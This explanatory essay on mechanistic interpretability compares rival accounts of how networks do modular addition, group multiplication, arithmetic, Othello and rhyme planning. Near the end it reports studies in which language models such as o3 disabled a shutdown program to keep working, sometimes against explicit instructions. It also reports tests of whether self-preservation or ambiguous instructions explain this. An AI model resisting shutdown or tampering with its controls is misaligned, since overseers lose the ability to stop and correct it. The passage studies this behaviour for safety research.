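In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to add modulo 113. Its attention mechanism combines information from the two numbers, in proportions that can depend on the numbers, and a middle layer of simple units then processes the result. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the possible pairs, which it first memorised. It started to get the other pairs right only much later in training.

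Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network had learned what researchers now call the Clock algorithm. It places each number on a circle and adds the angles. With 12 numbers, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so to add angles it has to multiply coordinates, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Each candidate answer then gets this score:

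Clock score = cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *k* is the angle between one number and the next, which is 30° on an ordinary clock face. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but 3 scores almost as high, at 0.87. Networks therefore use several circles with different values of *k*, or frequencies. On a circle with 150° between neighbouring numbers, 2 again scores 1, but 3 scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer a total of 2 and gives 3 a total of 0.

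Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five such circles. The Clock formula, summed over the five, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Activity along certain directions in the middle layer also closely followed the cosine and sine of *k*(*a* + *b*). Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores increased the network's errors, while removing everything except those five reduced them.

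The removal test shows that the circles matter, but any algorithm that used the same five circles would pass it. The fit to the scores is more specific evidence, but the researchers could not compare it with a rival's fit because nobody had yet proposed another algorithm that used circles.

### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a rival account. They trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. The other learned the task even though it had constant attention, which combines the two numbers' coordinates in fixed proportions and so can't multiply them.

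Zhong and colleagues worked out that it could do this by taking the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is in the direction of 7, a little inside the rim. Doubling the angle of 7, which is 210°, gives 420°, the position of 2. The midpoint of 11 and 3 is in the direction of 1, and doubling its angle of 30° also leads to 2. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line through 1 and 7, so the network only has to find which line, or thin pair of pizza slices, the midpoint is in. The scores are:

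Pizza score = |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. It makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are, as these examples with *k* = 30° show:

| Inputs | Right answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
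| 8 and 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

On the clock face, 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is also the centre, although their sum is different. The Pizza algorithm therefore fails on such pairs if it has only this circle. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. Which pairs these are differs between circles, so a network can compensate by combining circles. Zhong and colleagues found that the constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

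Both algorithms can answer every sum correctly, so the answers alone can't distinguish them, but the scores can. The scores are part of the network's output, so reading them doesn't require looking inside it. Like response times in psychology, they can differ between theories that predict the same answers.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues developed two measures to sort networks automatically. The first, distance irrelevance, is close to 1 if the difference between the two inputs hardly affects the right answer's score, as in the Clock algorithm, and close to 0 if it largely determines that score. It was 0.85 for a typical network with ordinary attention and 0.17 for one with constant attention. The second, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly small changes to each number's coordinates affect the scores. The effects should match in the Pizza algorithm because it adds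 the coordinates first, whereas the Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one number depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 33% for the network with ordinary attention and 99% for the one with constant attention.

The researchers also restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%.

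Some of this evidence was almost inevitable for networks with constant attention. These networks add the coordinates before doing anything else, so the two inputs will have nearly the same effect whatever the network learns. Zhong and colleagues also proved that adding the coordinates symmetrically always introduces a factor of cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2). The design alone therefore ruled out a Clock algorithm that multiplies in the attention mechanism. The networks with ordinary attention were more informative because they could have learned either algorithm.

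The researchers trained networks with different mixtures of the two kinds of attention to see when each algorithm appeared. The measures indicated Pizza in networks with little ordinary attention and Clock in networks with more, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher proportion of ordinary attention. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

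Most of the networks may have used neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm, although the evidence at this stage seemed to show which of the two each network used. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, and among deeper networks the share was between 6% and 12%. The rest used lines or more complicated curves.

### How the middle layer doubles an angle

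The Pizza algorithm requires the middle layer to double the midpoint's angle, which simple units have no obvious way to do. Zhong and colleagues described one way, but found that real networks did something more complicated. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how constant-attention networks do it.

Each unit responds most strongly to midpoints in one direction and raises the scores of answers near twice that angle. For example, a unit that prefers 210° favours the answer at 60°. A midpoint at 210° also activates units that prefer directions slightly to either side, and their effects balance out around the right answer. The preferred directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units' contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. With infinitely many units, the sum would become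 an integral over a full turn:

∫ max(0, cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) × cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The angle φ determines a unit's preferred direction. In the 512-unit network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the actual sums were within 3% to 5% of the integral.

This account describes one step of the Pizza algorithm in more detail, so the two are not rivals.

The same study also found that, over the whole network, the Clock formula fitted the scores better than the Pizza formula, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86%, even though this network had constant attention. The fit was better because most units also responded weakly at twice their main frequency. This adds a term proportional to −cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)) × cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which helps most when the two numbers are opposite each other and the Pizza score is weakest. For illustration,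 if the extra term had half the weight of the main one, the Pizza scores in the table would change from 1, 0.87, 0.50 and 0 to 0.50, 0.62, 0.75 and 0.50. These are much closer to the constant score that the Clock algorithm predicts.

Zhong and colleagues had compared the formulas on one circle at a time, which excludes any contribution from a second frequency. Across 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, this doubled frequency was the second strongest in about 84% of units. So a good fit to the Clock formula is weak evidence that a network multiplies coordinates in its attention mechanism. Nanda and colleagues might have been about as likely to get their 95% figure if their network had added the coordinates and then compensated.

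### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm, which is based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if an answer modulo 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2, 6 or 10, so the answer is 2.

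A prime such as 59 has no factors to use in this way, but a unit can still narrow the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its own circle. Units with other frequencies narrow it down to other groups, and only one answer is in all of them. The paper calls this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. It proves that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and in trained networks the number grew at about that rate.

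McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but the general algorithm doesn't specify whether scores depend on the difference between *a* and *b*, so it is compatible with both the Clock and Pizza formulas. Anyone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong still has to choose between them.

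The paper also reports that, in networks of every design tested, the input to most units in the first layer was a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. The two accounts disagree about this input, which should have been a wave in *a* + *b* if attention had already multiplied the coordinates.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. If attention multiplies the coordinates, the pairs 1 and 1, 8 and 6, and 11 and 3 should all lead to the same point on the rim of a circle, because they have the same sum modulo 12. If it adds them, the three pairs should lead to points at different distances from the centre, and the full set of pairs should fill a disc. The researchers took one Clock network and one Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues, and examined a group of units with the same frequency in each. In both,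 the points filled a disc. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each design. With either kind of attention, most units responded most strongly when the two inputs were equal or nearly equal, as they would if the inputs formed a disc. They concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

That conclusion is a little too strong, and "mostly Pizza, with a little Clock" would fit the results better. In the networks with ordinary attention, some units also had a component that depended on *a* + *b*, so attention seems to do a small amount of multiplication. The two designs still differed clearly in gradient symmetricity on average, although neither of Zhong and colleagues' measures separated every network.

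Whether the evidence refutes the Clock algorithm depends on how strictly the algorithm is defined. Nanda and colleagues said that the attention mechanism and the middle layer together compute the sine and cosine of *k*(*a* + *b*). A network that finds the midpoint, doubles its angle and compensates for opposite pairs gets roughly the same values, so it arguably fits that description. If it does, Pizza is a more detailed account of how a network can run the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues define the Clock algorithm more strictly, with attention itself doing the multiplication, and the disc is strong evidence against this. Under their definition the two algorithms are rivals, and recordings from inside the networks favour Pizza.

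Researchers still use the older name, Clock. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) treats the Clock algorithm as the established explanation of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, and describes attention and the middle layer as jointly combining the coordinates. This is the looser sense of "Clock", so it doesn't conflict with the disc.

A familiar algorithm can also look unfamiliar because researchers have described the activations in an unhelpful way. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks multiplied modulo a prime by adding on a circle. They had seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a method quite unlike the one for addition, because the numbers were kept in their usual order. When the numbers were ordered as successive powers of a suitable number, the networks turned out to use only a few frequencies. Modulo 7, for example, the successive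 powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth, which is 5, so multiplying numbers means adding their places in this list.

### The parallel dispute over reorderings

Other researchers disagreed about networks that combine reorderings of five items, of which there are 120. The network receives two reorderings and has to identify the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. This is an example of group multiplication, as is modular addition.

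In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, a grid of numbers that describes a movement in space. The network multiplies the two matrices and gives the highest score to the candidate whose matrix matches the product. The Clock algorithm is a special case in which every matrix is a rotation. The theory's predicted scores explained 84.8% of the variation in the actual scores, and removing the rest of the variation did not increase the network's errors.

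Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each unit helps check whether a particular item ends up in a particular position. Suppose the first reordering moves item 5 to one position, and the second moves the item in some position to the front. Item 5 ends up at the front only if those two positions are the same. A unit can test this by giving the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracting one position's value from the other's, which gives 0 only if the positions match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of item and position, are enough to identify the combined reordering. Mathematicians call the set of reorderings that pass a check a coset.

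Stander and colleagues then re-examined the earlier evidence. They proved that a network that counts passed checks would also produce scores that correlate with the matrix theory's predictions, so the correlation was only weak evidence for that theory. They found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each "matrix" is a single number, 1 or −1.

They also tested predictions of their own. A simple unit outputs 0 for any negative input, so it detects only half the mismatches, and other units have to detect the rest. They therefore predicted that replacing this function with the absolute value, which turns negative inputs into positive ones, would help. With this change, accuracy stayed at 100% and the network's error measure fell. Reversing the sign of one reordering's values reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing the signs of both left it at 100%, since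 matching values still cancelled out.

The matrix theory did not predict that the absolute value would help. But it also didn't specify how the units multiply matrices, so it's hard to say how improbable the result would have been if the theory were true. Chatham described this problem in brain imaging, where an undeveloped theory gives no definite probability to the data.

A third team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each side had missed part of the structure. The matrices swap the points within certain small sets that the network learns. For reorderings of five items, one such set has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. The same swaps can therefore be described with either matrices or cosets. But the claim that the units multiply the two matrices goes beyond this choice of description,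 and the evidence is against it.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each account could be used to prove that a network is accurate without trying every input, which should be possible if the account explains how the network works. A program based on the new account proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, and it ran three times faster than checking every pair of inputs. The team could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier account alone. This is evidence that the new account is more complete. For the other 55% of networks, the guarantee was weaker, either because the account fits them less well or because the proof overestimates the possible error.

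## Rival accounts of how language models perform tasks

The networks in the last section each learned one task, and researchers could write the rival accounts as formulas. Language models learn many tasks from text, and accounts of how they perform each one are usually less exact. Researchers have still presented internal evidence as decisive in several disputes. Among the five below, it favored one account fairly clearly only in the dispute over how models learn from examples in a prompt. In the disputes over arithmetic and a board game, the rival accounts proved partly compatible. The dispute over rhyming verse turned into one about which models plan and how far ahead. In the fifth dispute, about why models resist being shut down, most of the evidence that separated the accounts came from changing the prompt.

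### How language models add

Children learn to add from the right and carry. Researchers have proposed three other methods for language models.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers. They studied four models and located the parts that matter by replacing activations with those from a different problem. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads (components that copy information from one position in the text to another) bring the numbers and the operator to the final position. Simple units in the middle and late layers then produce the answer. About 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough for most of the model's performance.

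Many of these units respond to a recognisable pattern. One is most active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such units are active, and each makes 158 a little more likely. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one pattern.

If the model solves problems by applying these rules, disabling the units for one rule should mainly harm its accuracy on the problems that fit that rule. Nikankin and colleagues found this for most rules, although accuracy fell by an average of only 29 percentage points, from 95%. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to the other rules that apply to each problem. When they disabled units from all the rules that fit a given problem, accuracy fell much further than when they disabled the same number of units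 from rules that didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant units per layer left almost no correct answers.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that models use the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. In this account, a model represents each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The number 36, for example, is at position 0 on the first circle, 1 on the second, 6 on the third and 36 on the fourth. The line and circles together form a kind of helix.

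To test whether models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activations for its first number with those for another number, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum. The real activations raised it by 8.34 at the best layer. Activations rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect, so the result was not simply due to the curve's flexibility.

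Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the third account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using features, which are units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. The estimate only has to be within about five of the correct sum, because 95 is the only number between 87 and 97 that ends in 5.

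The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model looks up the last digit separately from the rest of the answer. But when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1.

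The two studies examined some of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the first two accounts can't both be right if they describe rival methods. But much of the evidence fits both. Suppose a unit adds up three waves that depend on the sum, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and each wave reaches its peak of 1 when the sum ends in 5. The total is 3 for sums that end in 5 and at most 0.5 for any other last digit. If the unit responds only to high totals, it will look like a rule for "the sum ends in 5", and disabling it will mainly harm sums that end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such waves described the inputs to GPT-J's important units fairly well. Activations based on the fitted waves gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones.

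The wave that repeats every 100 numbers changes slowly, so it can supply the rough size of the answer, much like the approximate path in Claude. All three accounts therefore combine rough information about size with exact information about the last digit. None includes a carry, which is consistent with the search described earlier that used rotations and failed to find a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B.

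The accounts still differ on whether the model forms a single representation of the sum for later layers to use, which the Clock account requires but a collection of independent rules does not. Kantamneni and Tegmark found some evidence for such a representation. At some layers, a nine-number description based only on the sum was a better substitute for the state at the final position than a general 27-number summary. But they could not isolate the step that turns the two numbers into their sum, which is where the Clock and Pizza accounts of modular addition disagree. They also accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods a model uses at once.

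The heuristics account covers more of arithmetic than the helix, which did worse than the statistical summary on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. Nikankin and colleagues had less success explaining mistakes. They expected wrong answers where few rules applied, but the problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant units on average than the ones it got right. In total, those units gave the correct answer only slightly less support than they did on the problems it got right.

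The evidence so far counts against the idea that models add by carrying digits or by using a memorised list of every sum, but it doesn't show that "heuristics" and "trigonometry" describe different mechanisms for addition. A better test would change the supposed representation of the sum and check whether all the rule-like units respond as if the sum had changed.

### Whether Othello-GPT tracks a board

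In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It learned to predict legal moves without being given the rules or shown a board.

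The network might have learned surface patterns, such as which moves tend to follow which, or it might have learned to work out the positions of the discs and use them to find legal moves. Behaviour on ordinary games can't easily separate these accounts, because enough surface patterns could also produce legal moves. But if the network uses an internal representation of the board, changing one disc in that representation should change which moves it predicts, even though the list of moves it was given stays the same.

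Li and colleagues trained probes to decode the state of the game board from the network's activations, then altered the activations until the probes decoded a different state. The network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This also worked for positions that no legal game could reach, where the network could not have memorised which moves usually come next. The result is hard to explain if the network has learned only surface patterns.

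One weakness was that the researchers had used flexible probes, after simple linear ones failed to read the colours of the discs. A flexible probe may compute the board itself, as the earlier discussion of alignment maps showed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) removed most of this worry by showing that linear probes worked well when trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to detect black and white, while the network represents the same black disc differently on alternate turns.

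*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) is a later report on how the network keeps its board up to date. It presents evidence of many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just played on D4, with their own disc on A4 and the opponent's on B4 and C4, then B4 and C4 now belong to the player who moved. Similar rules would be needed for other squares and directions. A programmer would probably write one general routine instead, which starts from the new disc, looks along each of the eight directions and changes the colour of any trapped discs.

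The report concluded that the rules were probably the whole method, but it could not rule out a general routine working alongside them. Nikankin and colleagues cite it as a parallel to their findings. They consider the arithmetic case more surprising because local rules could be enough to predict legal moves reliably, whereas no single rule is likely to work for all sums.

According to the report, many of the local rules calculate the state of the board, and the earlier interventions show that the network uses that state to choose moves. Othello-GPT therefore does track the board, though probably through a collection of local rules, and the surface-pattern account in its original form remains unsupported. Someone who thinks that a real model of the game must include a general routine could still deny that Othello-GPT has such a model, but that is a disagreement about the word "model", since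 both sides could accept the same description of the network.

### How models learn from examples in the prompt

If a prompt contains "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", a language model will usually answer "short". It picks up the task from two examples without any change to its weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning. Two accounts attribute this ability to different attention heads.

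Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads play a major role. They defined an induction head as one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came after it. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, the head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction the next time "Mrs" appears. Literal copying can't produce "short" in the example above, because the word isn't in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues therefore tried to show that the same heads also do something more general in large models.

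The rival account comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). It found attention heads, called function-vector heads, whose combined output seems to represent the task itself, such as "give the opposite". When researchers average this output over several prompts and add it to the activations for a new prompt with no examples, the model often carries out the task.

The two kinds of head are easy to confuse. In GPT-J, the heads that most influenced the task representation attended mainly to the answers in the examples ("cold" and "small"), much as an induction head would. But several of them did not show the induction pattern when the researchers gave the model random repeated sequences, so they probably had a different function.

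If induction heads drive in-context learning, disabling them should make models much worse at learning from examples, and disabling function-vector heads should matter less. If function-vector heads drive it, the reverse should hold. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models, the smallest with 70 million weights. They found that the two kinds are mostly distinct, but heads that score highly on one measure also tend to score fairly highly on the other.

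This overlap could have spoiled the test, because disabling the strongest induction heads would also disable some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also disabled each kind while leaving on the heads that ranked highly as the other kind. Function-vector heads mattered much more than induction heads for accuracy on tasks with a few examples, especially in larger models. Much of the induction heads' apparent importance had come from the overlap.

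Function-vector heads are therefore the better explanation for tasks like the one with opposites. The result weakens the original claim less than it may seem to, because Olsson and colleagues measured something different. They counted a model as learning in context if it predicted words late in a long text better than words near the beginning. Copying helps a model predict later words, since names and phrases tend to recur, so a model could improve on this measure without getting any better at finding opposites.

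Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training and found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads. They suggest that learning to copy may help a model learn the more abstract mechanism. This could explain why the appearance of induction heads had seemed closely tied to in-context learning, even if other heads contribute more to it in the finished model. Induction heads are still a standard example in the field, and the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses them as a case study in three chapters.

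### Whether models plan their rhymes

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one word at a time could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, or it could choose "rabbit" in advance and write the rest of the line to lead up to it.

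In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) divide the claim that a model plans into forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model represents a later word in advance, and this representation causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that come before it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition. A model that improvises may still have some early information about the rhyme, since the first line remains available to it, but it does not choose an ending in advance that shapes the whole next line.

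Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the newline character between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. They had expected to find improvisation. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a feature for "green" at one position after another, and the final word changed only when they did this at the newline. In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

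This is strong evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but weaker evidence that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the method may have failed to detect the plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model, so other groups have looked for planning in models with public weights.

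Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found signs of planning in all 23 models they tested, which ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in two different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight". Adding this difference at the end of a couplet's first line made the model rhyme with "-ight" instead of "-ing". For example, Gemma 2 9B originally completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but after the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

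In most of the models, this worked only at the last word of the first line, usually in the early layers. A change there may make the model treat the line as ending in a different sound. The second line's rhyme would then change whether the model planned it or improvised, so the change doesn't show which it did.

A second test by Maar and colleagues is more informative. They took a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the line before it, and asked the model to complete it. If the model had written the line to suit its rhyme, the remaining words should still make a word ending in "-ick" more likely than usual. This happened more often than chance in every model, and almost as often for the altered rhymes as for the original ones.

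Hanna and Ameisen ran a similar test on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and got a different result. They steered the models towards a new rhyme and compared two versions of the second line, one written under the same steering and one without it. If the models had written the first version to suit the new rhyme, they should have reached that rhyme more often from it than from the second version. The models reached it about equally often from both.

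The two tests differ in sensitivity. In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, the model was still being pushed towards the new rhyme when it chose the last word, which could have hidden a small advantage from the words before it. Maar and colleagues kept only those words, but their test doesn't show how early the preparation began. A model that settled on "night" only three words from the end could write "in the", and those two words would make "night" more likely.

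Other findings by both groups suggest that many models do prepare this late. In the Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen traced a process close to improvisation. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line ending cause it to attend to the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. In the largest model, they also found a few features for specific words that became active shortly before a phrase such as "in the night". Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry information about the rhyme and mainly affect words towards the end of the line.

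The same models can plan over very short distances in prose. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Qwen3 14B usually chose "an" when it was needed, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Disabling the features for the coming noun made the larger models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features made the models better at it.

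The newline provides a stricter test of whether a model plans a whole line ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on models from three families. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the rhyme better from the newline than from the first word after it. Ma and Rui then performed an interchange intervention, replacing the state at the newline with the state from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Only Gemma 3 27B often switched to the new rhyme. In the other models, information about the rhyme was present at the newline but had almost no effect on how the line ended.

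Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the newline plan in four small models and did not find it. His most direct test used pairs of poems that were identical up to the newline except for the last word before it, which set a different rhyme in each. Swapping the newline's state between the two poems hardly ever changed the rhyme of the next line.

| Study | Model | Intervention | Lines that took the new ending |
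|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Add a feature for a new final word | 70% |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3 27B | Replace the newline's state at the best layer | 63% |
| Ma and Rui | 13 other models, up to 70 billion weights | Replace the newline's state at every layer | 0% to 7% |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Replace the newline's state at every layer | 0.9%, against 0.3% without the change |

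Jacopin also showed that an intervention can strongly affect a model's output without changing the rhyme. When he added features for a new rhyming word at the newline in one model, that word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match. These features directly promote a word, so they may have been poor tools for changing a plan. The test in the table avoids this problem because it uses no features.

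Size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't seem to, although it is much larger than Gemma 3 27B, which does. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect in the smaller Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that move information about the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the newline. Other models may lack such heads because of differences in their design or training.

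An inert newline also doesn't prove that a model improvises from start to finish, since it could keep a plan somewhere else. Jacopin treats his result as a limit on where the original finding applies, not as a refutation. The evidence from 2026 suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku and a few Gemma models commit to a rhyme early in at least some poems, while many other models prepare one only in the last few words. Both sides of the original dispute had assumed that language models in general either plan their rhymes or don't. Researchers can use the same experiments to find out how far ahead a given model plans.

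### Why some models resisted being shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, reported a test in which it gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown program so that they could continue, sometimes even when the prompt had told them to allow the shutdown.

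One explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown was that they had acquired a drive to preserve themselves. Another was that they had received two instructions that seemed to conflict, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had guessed wrongly which mattered more. These accounts predict different behaviour, so they can be tested without looking for a representation of self-preservation in the activations. Clearer instructions should end the resistance if the instructions were the problem, but a drive for self-preservation should be harder to remove that way.

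Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, began by reading the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out as it worked. The model seemed to treat the shutdown as an obstacle to its task. The written reasoning suggested this explanation but could not confirm it, because a model's description of its own thinking can be wrong, as Claude's description of how it adds numbers was. So they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Gemini stopped interfering with the shutdown, and so did o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

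If the clearer prompt had a 95% chance of ending the resistance when the cause was confusion, and a 20% chance when it was self-preservation (both figures are invented), the result would favour confusion by almost 5 to 1. The result doesn't rule out a weak self-preservation drive that a firm instruction can override. But for these models and this task, unclear instructions are the better explanation, and the test could be run without access to the models' internals.

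The answer may not hold for every model. Palisade later reported, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), that several models sometimes interfered with shutdown even when the prompt explicitly told them not to. How often they did so depended on the wording, including how strongly it suggested that the model's own survival was at stake. Changing the wording about survival while keeping the task the same tests self-preservation more directly than the original experiment did, but it still tests only behaviour.

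Researchers can also check internal evidence against how a model responds to changed prompts. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), contestants receive a difficult maths problem and a model that has solved it. They must predict whether the model will still be right when the problem changes, for example when a triangle's sides are given different lengths. The organisers determine the correct prediction by testing the model on many changed versions. A model that relied on a shortcut should fail on most of them.

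The contest's organisers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion weights. A probe of its activations predicted correctly in 58% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, but its results varied between runs by almost 8 points. A method based on the model's confidence as it worked through the problem reached 69%. Both figures come from a small sample, and the contest exists to find better methods. So far, though, these methods are much less reliable than changing the problem and checking whether the model still gets it right.

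## When an account of internals explains and when it only redescribes

In the maths contest, an account of a model's internals earns points only if it helps predict how the model will do on a changed problem. Researchers often give accounts of internals without testing them this way. They name a component after the inputs that activate it, or list the components that matter, and offer the name or list as an explanation of how the model performs the task.

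An account of internals is only a redescription if it supports no prediction that separates one theory of the process from its rival. For example, language models usually complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A model could do this by finding the name that appears twice and ruling it out, or by finding the name that appears only once. Discovering components that attend to names and calling them "name heads" gives no reason to prefer either theory, because both methods need such components. Showing that the model fails when the name heads are disabled doesn't help either, since both theories predict the failure.

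*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier version of this complaint. Leavitt and Morcos argued in 2020 that pictures of what a network attends to often help researchers form intuitions without committing them to anything an experiment could refute.

### What a label commits anyone to

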